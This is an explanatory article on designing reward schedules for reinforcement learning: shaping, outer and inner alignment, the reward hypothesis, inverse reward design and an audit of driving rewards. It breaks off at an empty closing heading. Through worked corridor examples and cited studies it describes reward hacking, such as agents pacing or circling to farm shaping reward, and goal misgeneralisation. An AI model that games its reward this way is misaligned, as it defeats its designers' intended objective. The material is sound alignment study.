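# Reward schedules for reinforcement learning when the intended objective is not fixed in advance

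## Rewards, schedules, objectives and learned values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical score. In supervised learning, the more familiar branch, the program learns from examples labelled with the right answers. A reinforcement learner instead tries actions, receives a score, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever scored higher. The method has produced programs that play backgammon and Go well, and engineers also use it to control robots and to refine language models that have already learned from text.

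A person decides which events to reward and how large each reward is, often before anyone has said exactly what the finished program should do. To determine whether that decision can be right or wrong, and by what measure, we have to distinguish several things that people ordinarily call a "goal".

### How the learning works

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. For example, an agent might start on square 3 of a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, with a diamond on square 5 and a glass gem on square 1. At each time step the agent observes its situation, then moves one square left or right or stays put. The environment responds with a new situation and a number, the *reward*. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. Here an episode lasts at most ten steps, and the agent then starts again on square 3.

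The agent's rule for choosing actions, given what it observes, is its *policy*. A policy can be as plain as "always step right", though in most current work it is a large neural network. A *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to each state, action or outcome during training. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

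Here R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ is the reward after the second, and so on. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.9 to the return if it arrives on the second step and about 0.39 if it arrives on the tenth.

The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average return. If the policy is a neural network, the algorithm changes the network's numerical parameters so that actions that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. The agent has to find those actions first. If it has never reached square 5, it has no evidence of what happens there, and in a corridor of five thousand squares it might wander for a very long time before finding out.

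### What a reward schedule is

David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), which outlines a research programme on how trained agents acquire their values, describes a reinforcement schedule as "a pairing of world states and reinforcement events". Developers choose when those events happen, either by writing a rule or by having human overseers deliver them. Because amounts and timing also matter, *reward schedule* here means the whole plan of which events earn reward, how much they earn, in which situations and at what stage of training. Behavioural psychologists use "schedule" for rules of timing, such as a food pellet after every tenth lever press, whereas a reward schedule here also specifies what the agent has to do to earn reward.

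The reward function is only one part of the plan. Two designers could use the same reward function, 1 for the diamond and 0 for anything else, with different schedules. If one always leaves the diamond on square 5 and the other swaps the gems at random between episodes, their agents may well learn different things.

Three schedules for the corridor will serve as examples, all with the gems in their original places. Schedule A pays 1 for reaching the diamond and ends the episode. Schedule B keeps that payment and adds 0.1 for every step towards the diamond. Schedule C pays 1 for reaching either gem and ends the episode there. With no discounting, some possible episodes earn these returns:

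| What the agent does | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the diamond | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Walks to the glass gem and goes no further | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paces between squares 3 and 4, then reaches the diamond on the tenth step | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Stays on square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schedule B is a case of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for intermediate steps to speed up or steer learning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains that designers often attach rewards to means as well as ends because frequent rewards can produce useful behaviour sooner than a single reward at the finish. The table shows how this can go wrong. A step back carries no penalty and lets the agent earn another 0.1 on the way forward, so the agent earns the highest return under Schedule B by moving back and forth until the last moment.

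Discounting can reverse this. With γ at 0.9, the straight walk earns 1.09 under Schedule B and the ten-step dither earns about 0.77. Somebody therefore has to choose the discount too. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on when rewards can express a goal, describes one arrangement in which the designer supplies rewards and discounts to the agent as separate inputs.

### Objective, schedule and values

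The "goal" of an agent trained on Schedule A can mean three things. It can mean the *intended objective*, which is what the designer hopes the agent will bring about. It can mean the event that Schedule A rewards with 1. Or it can mean the agent's *learned values*, which are whatever considerations steer its choices after training, in new situations as well as familiar ones. Learned values need not involve feeling or conscience, so a tendency to head for the right-hand wall would count.

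The intended objective and the schedule differ because they belong to different parties. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that the preferences that matter in practice often come from a designer who wants a separate learning agent to pursue some purpose, and that this designer may observe more than the agent does. For example, a jeweller can tell diamond from glass when an agent with a cheap camera might not be able to. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses r* for a reward function that represents the designer's preferences and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises instead. The two differ because the designer's preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly.

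The gap between the schedule and the learned values is easier to miss. The online essay *two notions of a goal* describes it as the difference between a success metric and a target state. The reward function is a success metric, which scores what the agent did. A target state is something the agent steers towards. The agent acquires its target states mostly through training, with the score as feedback. The way the return is calculated doesn't guarantee that the agent will steer towards what the score measures.

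In the corridor under Schedule A, an agent that walks right in every episode always collects the full reward, whether it is heading for diamonds, for square 5, or simply rightwards. Alex Turner makes the general point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) with a case in which the agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training that selects for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The same is true of anything else that always accompanies the reward, so a perfect training record cannot show which of these things the agent has learned to pursue.

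Other writers have drawn up similar divisions that end with behaviour instead of learned values. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. The AI laboratory DeepMind has used a near-identical scheme, which Analytics India Magazine reported under the nicknames "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour". Anyone can record behaviour, but two agents that behave identically in the corridor can hold different values, and the difference only becomes visible when somebody changes the corridor. A question about what a schedule has produced is therefore a question about learned values, and behaviour in training is evidence about them.

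### Which schedule is correct?

Schedule A is a good choice if the objective is to reach diamonds. It rewards only the diamond, whereas B rewards dithering and C rewards glass.

Now suppose the designer wants more diamonds to exist. The corridor holds one diamond before and after the agent moves, wherever it goes, so every row of the table should get the same score under this objective. All three schedules instead score some rows higher than others. Strictly speaking, the correct schedule for the corridor gives no reward for anything, and an agent would learn nothing from it. A designer who hopes to build a diamond-making machine might still start with Schedule A, on the theory that early practice at reaching diamonds leaves an agent with some lasting attraction to them. Whether that works would depend on how the agent develops, but the scoring in the corridor would be equally wrong either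 way.

Suppose instead that the agent serves an owner who has not yet said what they want. Real tasks can resemble this case. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) attributes part of the difficulty of designing reward functions to the user's having only an implicit understanding of the task objective. The owner of the corridor might turn out to want the diamond, or the glass gem to replace one missing from a brooch, or might want both left alone. Schedule A rewards the agent for guessing "diamond". Schedule C seems more impartial, but it rewards the agent for taking a gem before the owner has chosen one. Waiting on square 3, two steps from both gems, may be the most useful thing to do, but all three schedules give zero reward for it.

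So the assessment of the same three schedules changes with the aim, even though the rewards in the table stay the same. Someone has to specify what a schedule is for before anyone can judge whether it is correct.

### Accurate labelling and instilling

Even a fully stated objective leaves an ambiguity, because there are two things a designer could want from a schedule.

A schedule has *accurate labelling* if it scores behaviour as the objective would. For a stated objective and a small environment, a designer can check this by hand before training, by listing the possible episodes, scoring each by the objective, and comparing those scores with the schedule's returns. Schedule A passes this check if the objective is to reach diamonds.

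The other is *instilling*: the schedule causes an agent, through training, to hold the intended values. No inspection of the reward function alone can establish this, since the outcome also depends on what the agent can perceive, how it learns and which situations it meets. The obvious test is to put the trained agent somewhere new. Swap the gems in the corridor. An agent steered by diamonds now walks left to square 1, while an agent steered by direction walks right and ends up standing on the glass, although both earned a return of 1 in every episode of training. DeepMind (2022) uses the term *goal misgeneralisation* for the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training, and stresses that it can happen even when the designers trained the system with a correct specification. (AI safety researchers often speak of "outer alignment" for the fit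 between the objective and the reward, and "inner alignment" for the fit between the reward and what the agent pursues.)

An accurate reward schedule can therefore fail to instil the intended objective. It can also be a poor way to get the desired behaviour. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) showed this in an early study that defined the designer's goal and the agent's reward separately. A simulated bird hunted for worms in three dead-end corridors, and each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer's goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible. In one experiment, the bird could not see a worm until it stood on the same square, and it kept no record of which corridors it had already searched.

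With the designer's own reward of 1 for each worm, this bird ate fewer than two worms on average in 200,000 steps. A bird that moved at random would have eaten about 1,200. The researchers then searched for a better reward and found one that put a small weight on eating and a much larger weight on actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place. With that reward it ate about 14,900. An ideal agent that kept track of where it had looked ate about 23,000.

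In a companion experiment where the bird could see the worm from anywhere, the designer's own reward did as well as any other once the bird could also plan eight steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that a different reward has no advantage for an agent without computational limits. Even if they are right, part of the problem could remain for more capable agents. These birds calculated their moves directly from the reward function, so they pursued the reward by construction, but a neural network trained on rewards may not. The experiment also counted only worms eaten in the same grid, so it doesn't show what the birds would have pursued elsewhere.

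Researchers disagree about which standard a designer should care about. Turner argues that most practitioners treat reward as a statement of how good each state or action is, and that this is usually a mistake. He thinks reward should serve as a reinforcement schedule, and that designers should judge the agent that results. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* makes a related demand that researchers find out which reward functions would produce something other than a callous sociopath, or establish that none would.

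Either demand requires predicting the values a schedule will produce, and there is little theory for doing this. In one post, Udell set out a research programme to predict specific learned values in advance from the reinforcement an agent receives, and wrote that the attempt would probably fail.

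## What makes a schedule correct for an objective that is already stated

A stated objective ranks policies from better to worse, and a reward schedule ranks them by *expected return*, the average return a policy yields when chance plays a part. These rankings can agree to different degrees, so a designer checking the schedule against the objective has to decide how closely they should match.

The strictest standard is *same ranking*, which requires the schedule to order every pair of policies as the objective does, including ties. Under *same best policies*, the schedule and the objective have the same optimal policies but may rank the rest differently. Under *no conflict*, the schedule never scores one policy strictly higher than another when the objective scores it strictly lower, so an agent can't raise its return by switching to a policy that is worse for the objective. Same ranking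 guarantees both of the other standards. No conflict doesn't guarantee same best policies, because a schedule that gives zero reward for everything conflicts with no objective but makes every policy optimal.

If the objective is to reach the diamond in the corridor, Schedule B, which adds 0.1 for every step towards the diamond, does fairly well when episodes last ten steps. Complete episodes that reach the diamond earn at least 1.2 and those that miss it earn at most 0.5, so the step rewards only affect how B ranks complete episodes with the same outcome.

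Now let episodes run for 100 steps, still without discounting. An agent that paces between squares 3 and 4 the whole time takes 50 steps towards the diamond and earns 5.0, while walking straight to the diamond still earns 1.2. The reward function is the same as before, but B now conflicts with the objective. (Pacing overtakes the straight walk once the limit reaches 25 steps.)

Whether the right policies still earn the most under B depends on the agent. An agent that can count steps earns the most, 6.1, by pacing for 98 steps and then taking the diamond, which satisfies the objective. An agent that sees only its current square can't time its exit this way, and it earns over four times as much from endless pacing as from the direct walk.

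### Outer and inner alignment

Evan Hubinger, who introduced the terms outer and inner alignment with his collaborators, defines them more fully in the post *clarifying inner alignment terminology*. An objective function is *outer aligned* if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. A model is *intent aligned* if pursuing its apparent goal without mistakes wouldn't lead to actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. In reinforcement learning, performing optimally means following the best policy in the environment the agent meets during and after training.

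Outer alignment is therefore slightly weaker than "same best policies". Every policy the schedule ranks highest must be acceptable, but other acceptable policies can rank lower. The definition places no condition on the lower-ranked policies, which an agent passes through while it learns. With 100 steps, Schedule B is outer aligned for the agent that counts steps, as long as the designer doesn't mind the pacing, even though B scores pacing forever far above walking to the diamond.

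*Inner alignment* applies to what Hubinger calls a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. The model is inner aligned if the policy that best serves its own objective is acceptable under the training objective. For models that don't search this way, Hubinger uses the broader term *objective robustness*.

These definitions have problems. A commenter on the post pointed out that a model can score perfectly on a finite dataset by memorising the answers. If memorisation never counts as intent aligned, no objective function could be outer aligned. Hubinger replied that he needs the model to give the optimal answer for every input it actually receives. But he accepted that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down where it isn't.

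*Outer vs inner misalignment* offers a more practical test. If the trained agent competently does something undesirable in a new situation, check what the original reward function would have paid. High reward indicates an outer failure and low reward an inner one. Take the agent that walks right onto the glass after a swap of the gems. Schedule A would have paid 0, so this is an inner failure. Schedule C would have paid 1, and an agent trained on C would have an outer failure. (Turner rejects the whole division: CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises his case that it adds unnecessary difficulties.)

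### Which objectives can rewards express?

A designer can find the right reward function only if one exists. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that one always does, because everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. This is his *reward hypothesis*. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to be true.

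The proof depends on some choices about what the words mean. A goal is a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, the goal always ranks the histories it produces at least as high. Rewards may carry a discount that varies with what has just happened. The hypothesis holds for a goal if some reward function and discount rank policies as the goal does, which is the same-ranking standard. The goal then has to satisfy five axioms:

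- *Completeness*: it compares any two gambles, even if only to call them equal.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
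- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting an event t in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), whatever the futures are.

Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. A goal that meets them has a utility function u, which gives each history a number whose expected value ranks the gambles. The designer could already turn this into a reward by paying the agent, after each event, the amount by which that event raised u. But the right payment might depend on everything that had happened so far, and somebody would have to remember it all. Temporal γ-indifference removes the need for memory, because utility then takes the form

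u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where h is the rest of the history and r(t) depends only on the latest event. A reward with this property is a *Markov reward*. The theorem runs in both directions, so a goal that breaks any of the five axioms has no Markov reward that expresses it in this sense.

Some ordinary goals violate the independence axiom. Suppose a self-driving taxi should be as fast as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. The fast route exceeds the budget, so the slow route is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi takes its route or stays parked all day. This halves the average energy use of both plans. If both now fit the budget, the fast route is better. Independence rules out this reversal because the coin toss changes both plans in the same way.

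An objective that strongly penalizes variable returns causes a different problem. If the agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses another 0 or 1, it should choose the opposite of what it received to keep the total steady. The right choice therefore depends on the past, which violates temporal γ-indifference, but the designer can fix this by including the earlier result in the current state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines when a Markov reward can express risk-sensitive goals like this one and goals that combine several objectives.

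In the earlier paper *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) started from behaviour instead of preferences over histories. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of possible sequences of states and actions. For each kind of task, they found examples that no Markov reward can express.

In one of these, a robot moves back and forth between two rooms. In each room it presses a red or a green button, and either button sends it to the other room. Its policy fixes one colour per room, and the designer wants the colours to differ. The reward can depend on the room and the button, but not on what the robot pressed last time. Let L_red and L_green be the total discounted reward the robot collects in the left room if it always presses red or green there, and let R_red and R_green be the same totals for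 the right room.

| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Yes | L_red + R_green |
| Green | Red | Yes | L_green + R_red |
| Red | Red | No | L_red + R_red |
| Green | Green | No | L_green + R_green |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to L_red + L_green + R_red + R_green, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, whatever the four numbers are, if both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, both unacceptable policies have it too.

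*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* traces the failure to temporal γ-indifference, since the better button in the second room depends on which one the robot pressed in the first. Adding the last colour pressed to the robot's state solves the problem, because the designer can then reward a change of colour. The example therefore shows that a reward function needs the right information about the situation, and it is weaker evidence that some goals cannot be expressed as rewards.

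Abel and colleagues also measured how common such failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that takes a finite environment and a stated task, then either returns a reward function that expresses the task or reports that none exists. The designer has to know the environment, though. They also proved that even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them.

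### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Schedule B's trouble with pacing also appeared in a 1998 experiment that Klassen (2016) quotes in lecture slides on reward shaping. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

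Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the general remedy in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. For each move from s to a new state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted total of these extra rewards is

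γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

because the potential of every state in between enters the sum once on arrival and leaves it on departure. If the term for the last state vanishes, shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(first state). The best policies stay the best, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the order of all the other policies survives too. Potential-based shaping therefore meets the same-ranking standard, measured against the reward function the designer started with.

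Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward other than potential-based shaping can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer can assume more about how the environment works. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even with some kinds of knowledge about the environment.

To apply this to Schedule B, give square 3 a potential of 0, add 0.1 for each square to the right and subtract 0.1 for each square to the left. Without discounting, the formula pays 0.1 for a step towards the diamond, as B already does, and charges 0.1 for a step away. The loop between squares 3 and 4 is then worth nothing. With the 100-step limit, the returns are:

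| What the agent does | A | B | B with a charge for steps away | B with the charge and a final settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the diamond | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Paces for all 100 steps | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paces for 98 steps, then takes the diamond | 1 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Walks to square 4 and stays there | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Walks to the glass gem and stays there | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

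The charge alone does not remove all of the extra reward. An agent that stops on square 4 keeps 0.1 for getting near the diamond, though the objective gives no credit for that. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that any limit on the length of an episode creates this bias, since the last state depends on the policy. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends. In the corridor, the agent's last move then cancels any reward it still holds for getting near the diamond, whether it has found the diamond or run out of time, so every episode earns exactly what it earns under Schedule A.

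Discounting requires one more correction. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 that arrives one step after a reward of 0.1 cancels only 0.09 of it, so each round trip earns a small net reward. The formula prevents this by giving a reward of 0.09 for the step from square 3 to square 4 and a penalty of 0.1 for the step back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but that the theorem guarantees no policy raises its total return by looping.

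Designers still leave these corrections out. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) used a language model to generate shaping rewards, and acknowledges that they lack the discount correction and are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. It singles out bonuses that repeat at every step, which can favour longer episodes, as Schedule B does.

A good potential can make learning much faster. The ideal choice for Φ(s) is the best return available from s, but a designer who knew that for every state would have little need to train an agent. A rough estimate, such as one based on the distance to the goal, can still help a lot. The guarantee covers only the added rewards, so if Schedule A is wrong for the objective, a shaped version of it will be wrong in the same way.

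### Why imperfect rewards almost always conflict with the objective

Designers who have to use a proxy for the objective might reasonably hope for no conflict, where the proxy misses some distinctions but never rewards an agent for making things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this hope into a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

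J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The reward functions are *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists. Schedules A and B are hackable in the 100-step corridor because pacing scores higher than the direct walk under B and lower under A.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is really worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot follows a definite plan about which rooms to clean. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because a clean attic earns more proxy reward than a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

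Ignoring differences in value can also be harmless or harmful. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 per room is unhackable if the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead of 2, the proxy fails, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen even though they are worth only 2.5.

The harmless proxies are safe only if the robot is limited to its eight deterministic plans. If it can also act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. A policy that cleans only the attic, with a 60% chance of doing so each day, averages 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

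The same thing happens in every finite environment, because expected return is linear. It is the sum, over every state and action, of the reward for taking that action there multiplied by how often the policy does so (discounted where necessary). These frequencies are the policy's *visit counts*. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and a reward function is a uniform slope across the space of these points, with one uphill direction. If two reward functions slope in different directions, some small step goes up one slope and down the other. As long as policies can vary slightly in every direction, there is a policy at the end of that step, and the two reward functions rank it and the starting policy in opposite orders.

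Skalse and colleagues conclude that, across all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them scores every policy equally. So a designer who asks only that the schedule not conflict with the objective, but also wants it to teach the agent something, still needs the two to produce the same ranking. The same result holds when considering only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still allow small variations in every direction.

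Unhackability is easier to achieve when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that for almost any such set, every reward function has an unhackable counterpart that ranks the policies differently without scoring them all the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails when the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. It also extends the argument to agents that train in an imperfect simulation, where errors can reverse which of two policies scores higher even if the reward function is right.

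A hackable pair only makes hacking possible, and Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict because it counts conflicts that training would be very unlikely to find. In their example, an agent neglects the dishes to solve climate change. This policy scores low on a dishwashing reward and high on human values, so the pair is hackable, but no one expects an agent to stumble on that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later definitions could ignore small losses or weigh each conflict by how likely training is to reach it.

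Another option is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of just two, the policy that is best under the repaired reward and a reference policy. That is much less than safety across all policies, but it does cover the comparison that matters if the choice is between deploying the new policy and keeping the old one. (A further response, inverse reward design, treats the written reward function as evidence about the objective.)

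### An audit of reward functions for driving

Self-driving cars offer a practical test, since people broadly agree about many features of good driving. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function without committing to any particular learning algorithm:

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
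| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of for outcomes, with no good argument that they are safe |
| Mismatched preferences | People agree that one drive is better than another, and the reward function ranks them the other way |
| Risk tolerance | The reward function favours gambles that people would find unacceptable |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in a pattern that the reward encourages |
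| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two parts of the reward measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted rewards until agents performed better, without examining the side effects |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits the discount, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode |

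Failing any of the first four checks, down to learnable loopholes, means that the reward function has a problem. The other four give warnings.

A designer can check the risk tolerance implied by a reward function by calculating the crash probability at which setting out and staying at home have equal expected returns. If the reward is 10 for arriving, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying at home, that probability is 1 in 11. This reward function therefore favours setting out in a car that crashes on one trip in twelve. If that risk is unacceptable, the penalty is far too small.

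Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues when the survey began. Most of the reward functions failed the tests for shaping, preferences and risk tolerance, and on some of these tests all of them failed. Thirteen publications clearly used reward shaping and two more arguably did, although the researchers acknowledge that this classification is partly subjective when a paper doesn't discuss shaping.

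The shaping rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, to pass other vehicles or to steer straight at all times. These habits are reasonable on most roads, but each can be wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues also warn that shaping can seem successful because the agent learns faster, even as it lowers the best performance the agent can reach.

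The survey covers one field, and its evidence that the same flaws are common elsewhere is only anecdotal. It also found no research on measuring how well a reward function fits the interests of the people it affects, so its checks can show that a reward function is bad but not that it is good.

Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked for a comprehensive way to validate driving rewards and found only these eight checks. It describes them as hard to apply by hand because no one can examine every traffic situation for undesirable behavior that a reward function might encourage. As a first step towards automating the checks, it suggests using existing software that generates critical traffic scenarios.

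## What correctness can mean when the objective is open or partly known

The standards for a stated objective all compare two rankings of policies, one from the schedule and one from the objective. Often nobody can supply the objective's ranking. The reason matters, because an owner who wants the diamond but describes it badly needs a different schedule from an owner who hasn't chosen a gem yet. The owner of the corridor could be in any of four positions:

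| The owner | In the corridor | A correct schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Has a definite goal but states it imperfectly | Wants the diamond, and writes a reward that leaves out something else that matters | Gives the agent good evidence about the goal |
| Will set the goal later | Will ask for one of the gems tomorrow | Rewards staying able to meet the request, then meeting it |
| Has not settled on a goal | Two heirs own the gems and have not decided what to do with them | Respects whatever all the candidate goals agree on |
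| Wants only a certain kind of agent | Wants an agent that values diamonds, whatever it does in the corridor | Produces that agent |

### A definite goal, stated imperfectly

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tries out reward functions on maps of grass and dirt until the robot behaves well. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function assigns lava an arbitrary value. If the robot later encounters lava and treats that value as what she intended, it may drive into the lava.

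*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, and interpret it in light of the environment its engineer had in mind. If her reward function produced good behaviour on grass and dirt, it is good evidence about the true reward on those terrains but no evidence about lava.

Each route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass, dirt and lava squares it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the reward for a route is wᵀφ(ξ), the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The true weights are w*, the weights the engineer wrote down are w̃, and the training environment is M̃. The vector φ̃ gives the average feature counts of the routes that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃.

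The robot needs a model of how the engineer chose w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she tends to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in training, as judged by her true goal:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures her skill. If β is 0, she writes reward functions at random. If β is large, she almost always writes one that gets nearly the best possible behaviour in training. Bayes' rule then turns this likelihood around and gives the probability that any candidate w is the true reward:

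P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's prior probability. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function the engineer could have written, using the feature counts each would have produced. Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate from becoming more probable just because it gives every route a high score.

If training contained no lava, the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), so the lava weight does not affect the calculation. As long as the robot's initial beliefs about lava did not depend on the other weights, those beliefs do not change.

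Suppose that, under those beliefs, lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely. Reaching the target adds 20 to the total reward, and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes four steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour takes six steps and avoids lava.

| Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | 14 |
| 0 | 16 | 14 |
| +10 | 26 | 14 |
| *Average* | 16 | 14 |
| *Worst case* | 6 | 14 |

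A planner that maximises expected value crosses the lava to save two steps, because the possible weights for lava average to 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over reward functions always gives the same plan as using the average reward function, so the robot's uncertainty doesn't affect what it does. A planner that compares worst cases takes the detour, which forgoes 12 points if the unfamiliar terrain is really worth +10. The researchers acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava.

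Worst-case planning also depends on the planner's reference point. The table gives each route's score relative to staying put, which is worth 0 whatever the lava weight is. If the planner instead scores routes relative to the short route across the lava, that route always scores 0 and the detour scores 8, −2 or −12. The detour's worst case is then −12, so the planner drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered several reference points, including the robot's starting state and its average behaviour in training. With the starting state as the reference point, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.

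"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps with lava on about 5% of the squares, after training maps with none, and recorded how often the robot touched lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed about every terrain in training but disagreed about lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. A robot that took the reward literally could head for this lava if it was closer than a real target. The robot that used inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed. It avoided lava more reliably than the literal robot in both versions.

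In harder versions, the robot had no terrain labels, only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When a linear formula converted the 50 numbers into a reward, the results were similar to those in the simpler versions. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse. The classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as the target, and the inference had to rely on labels that left out some of the information in the original numbers.

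These experiments used a formula to simulate the engineer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the engineer's mistakes follow no pattern, and they left tests with human designers for later work. The true reward also has to be among the candidates. If the robot describes terrain by its colour values, for instance, there may be no weights on red, green and blue that come close to what the engineer wants.

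The method can even make the robot doubt a correctly stated goal. The gems in the corridor never move during training, so "reach the diamond" and "reach square 5" would produce the same behaviour. Unless one was more plausible beforehand, the inference assigns them equal probability, even if the designer wrote "diamond" and meant it. If the gems are later swapped, a worst-case planner has no reason to leave square 3, because each end of the corridor might be worth nothing. The designer can prevent this by moving the gems around during training. By this standard, the correctness of a schedule depends on its environments as well as its rewards. The environments should distinguish the true goal from its rivals wherever the difference will matter, and where they don't, the agent should remain uncertain.

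### Rewards as observations

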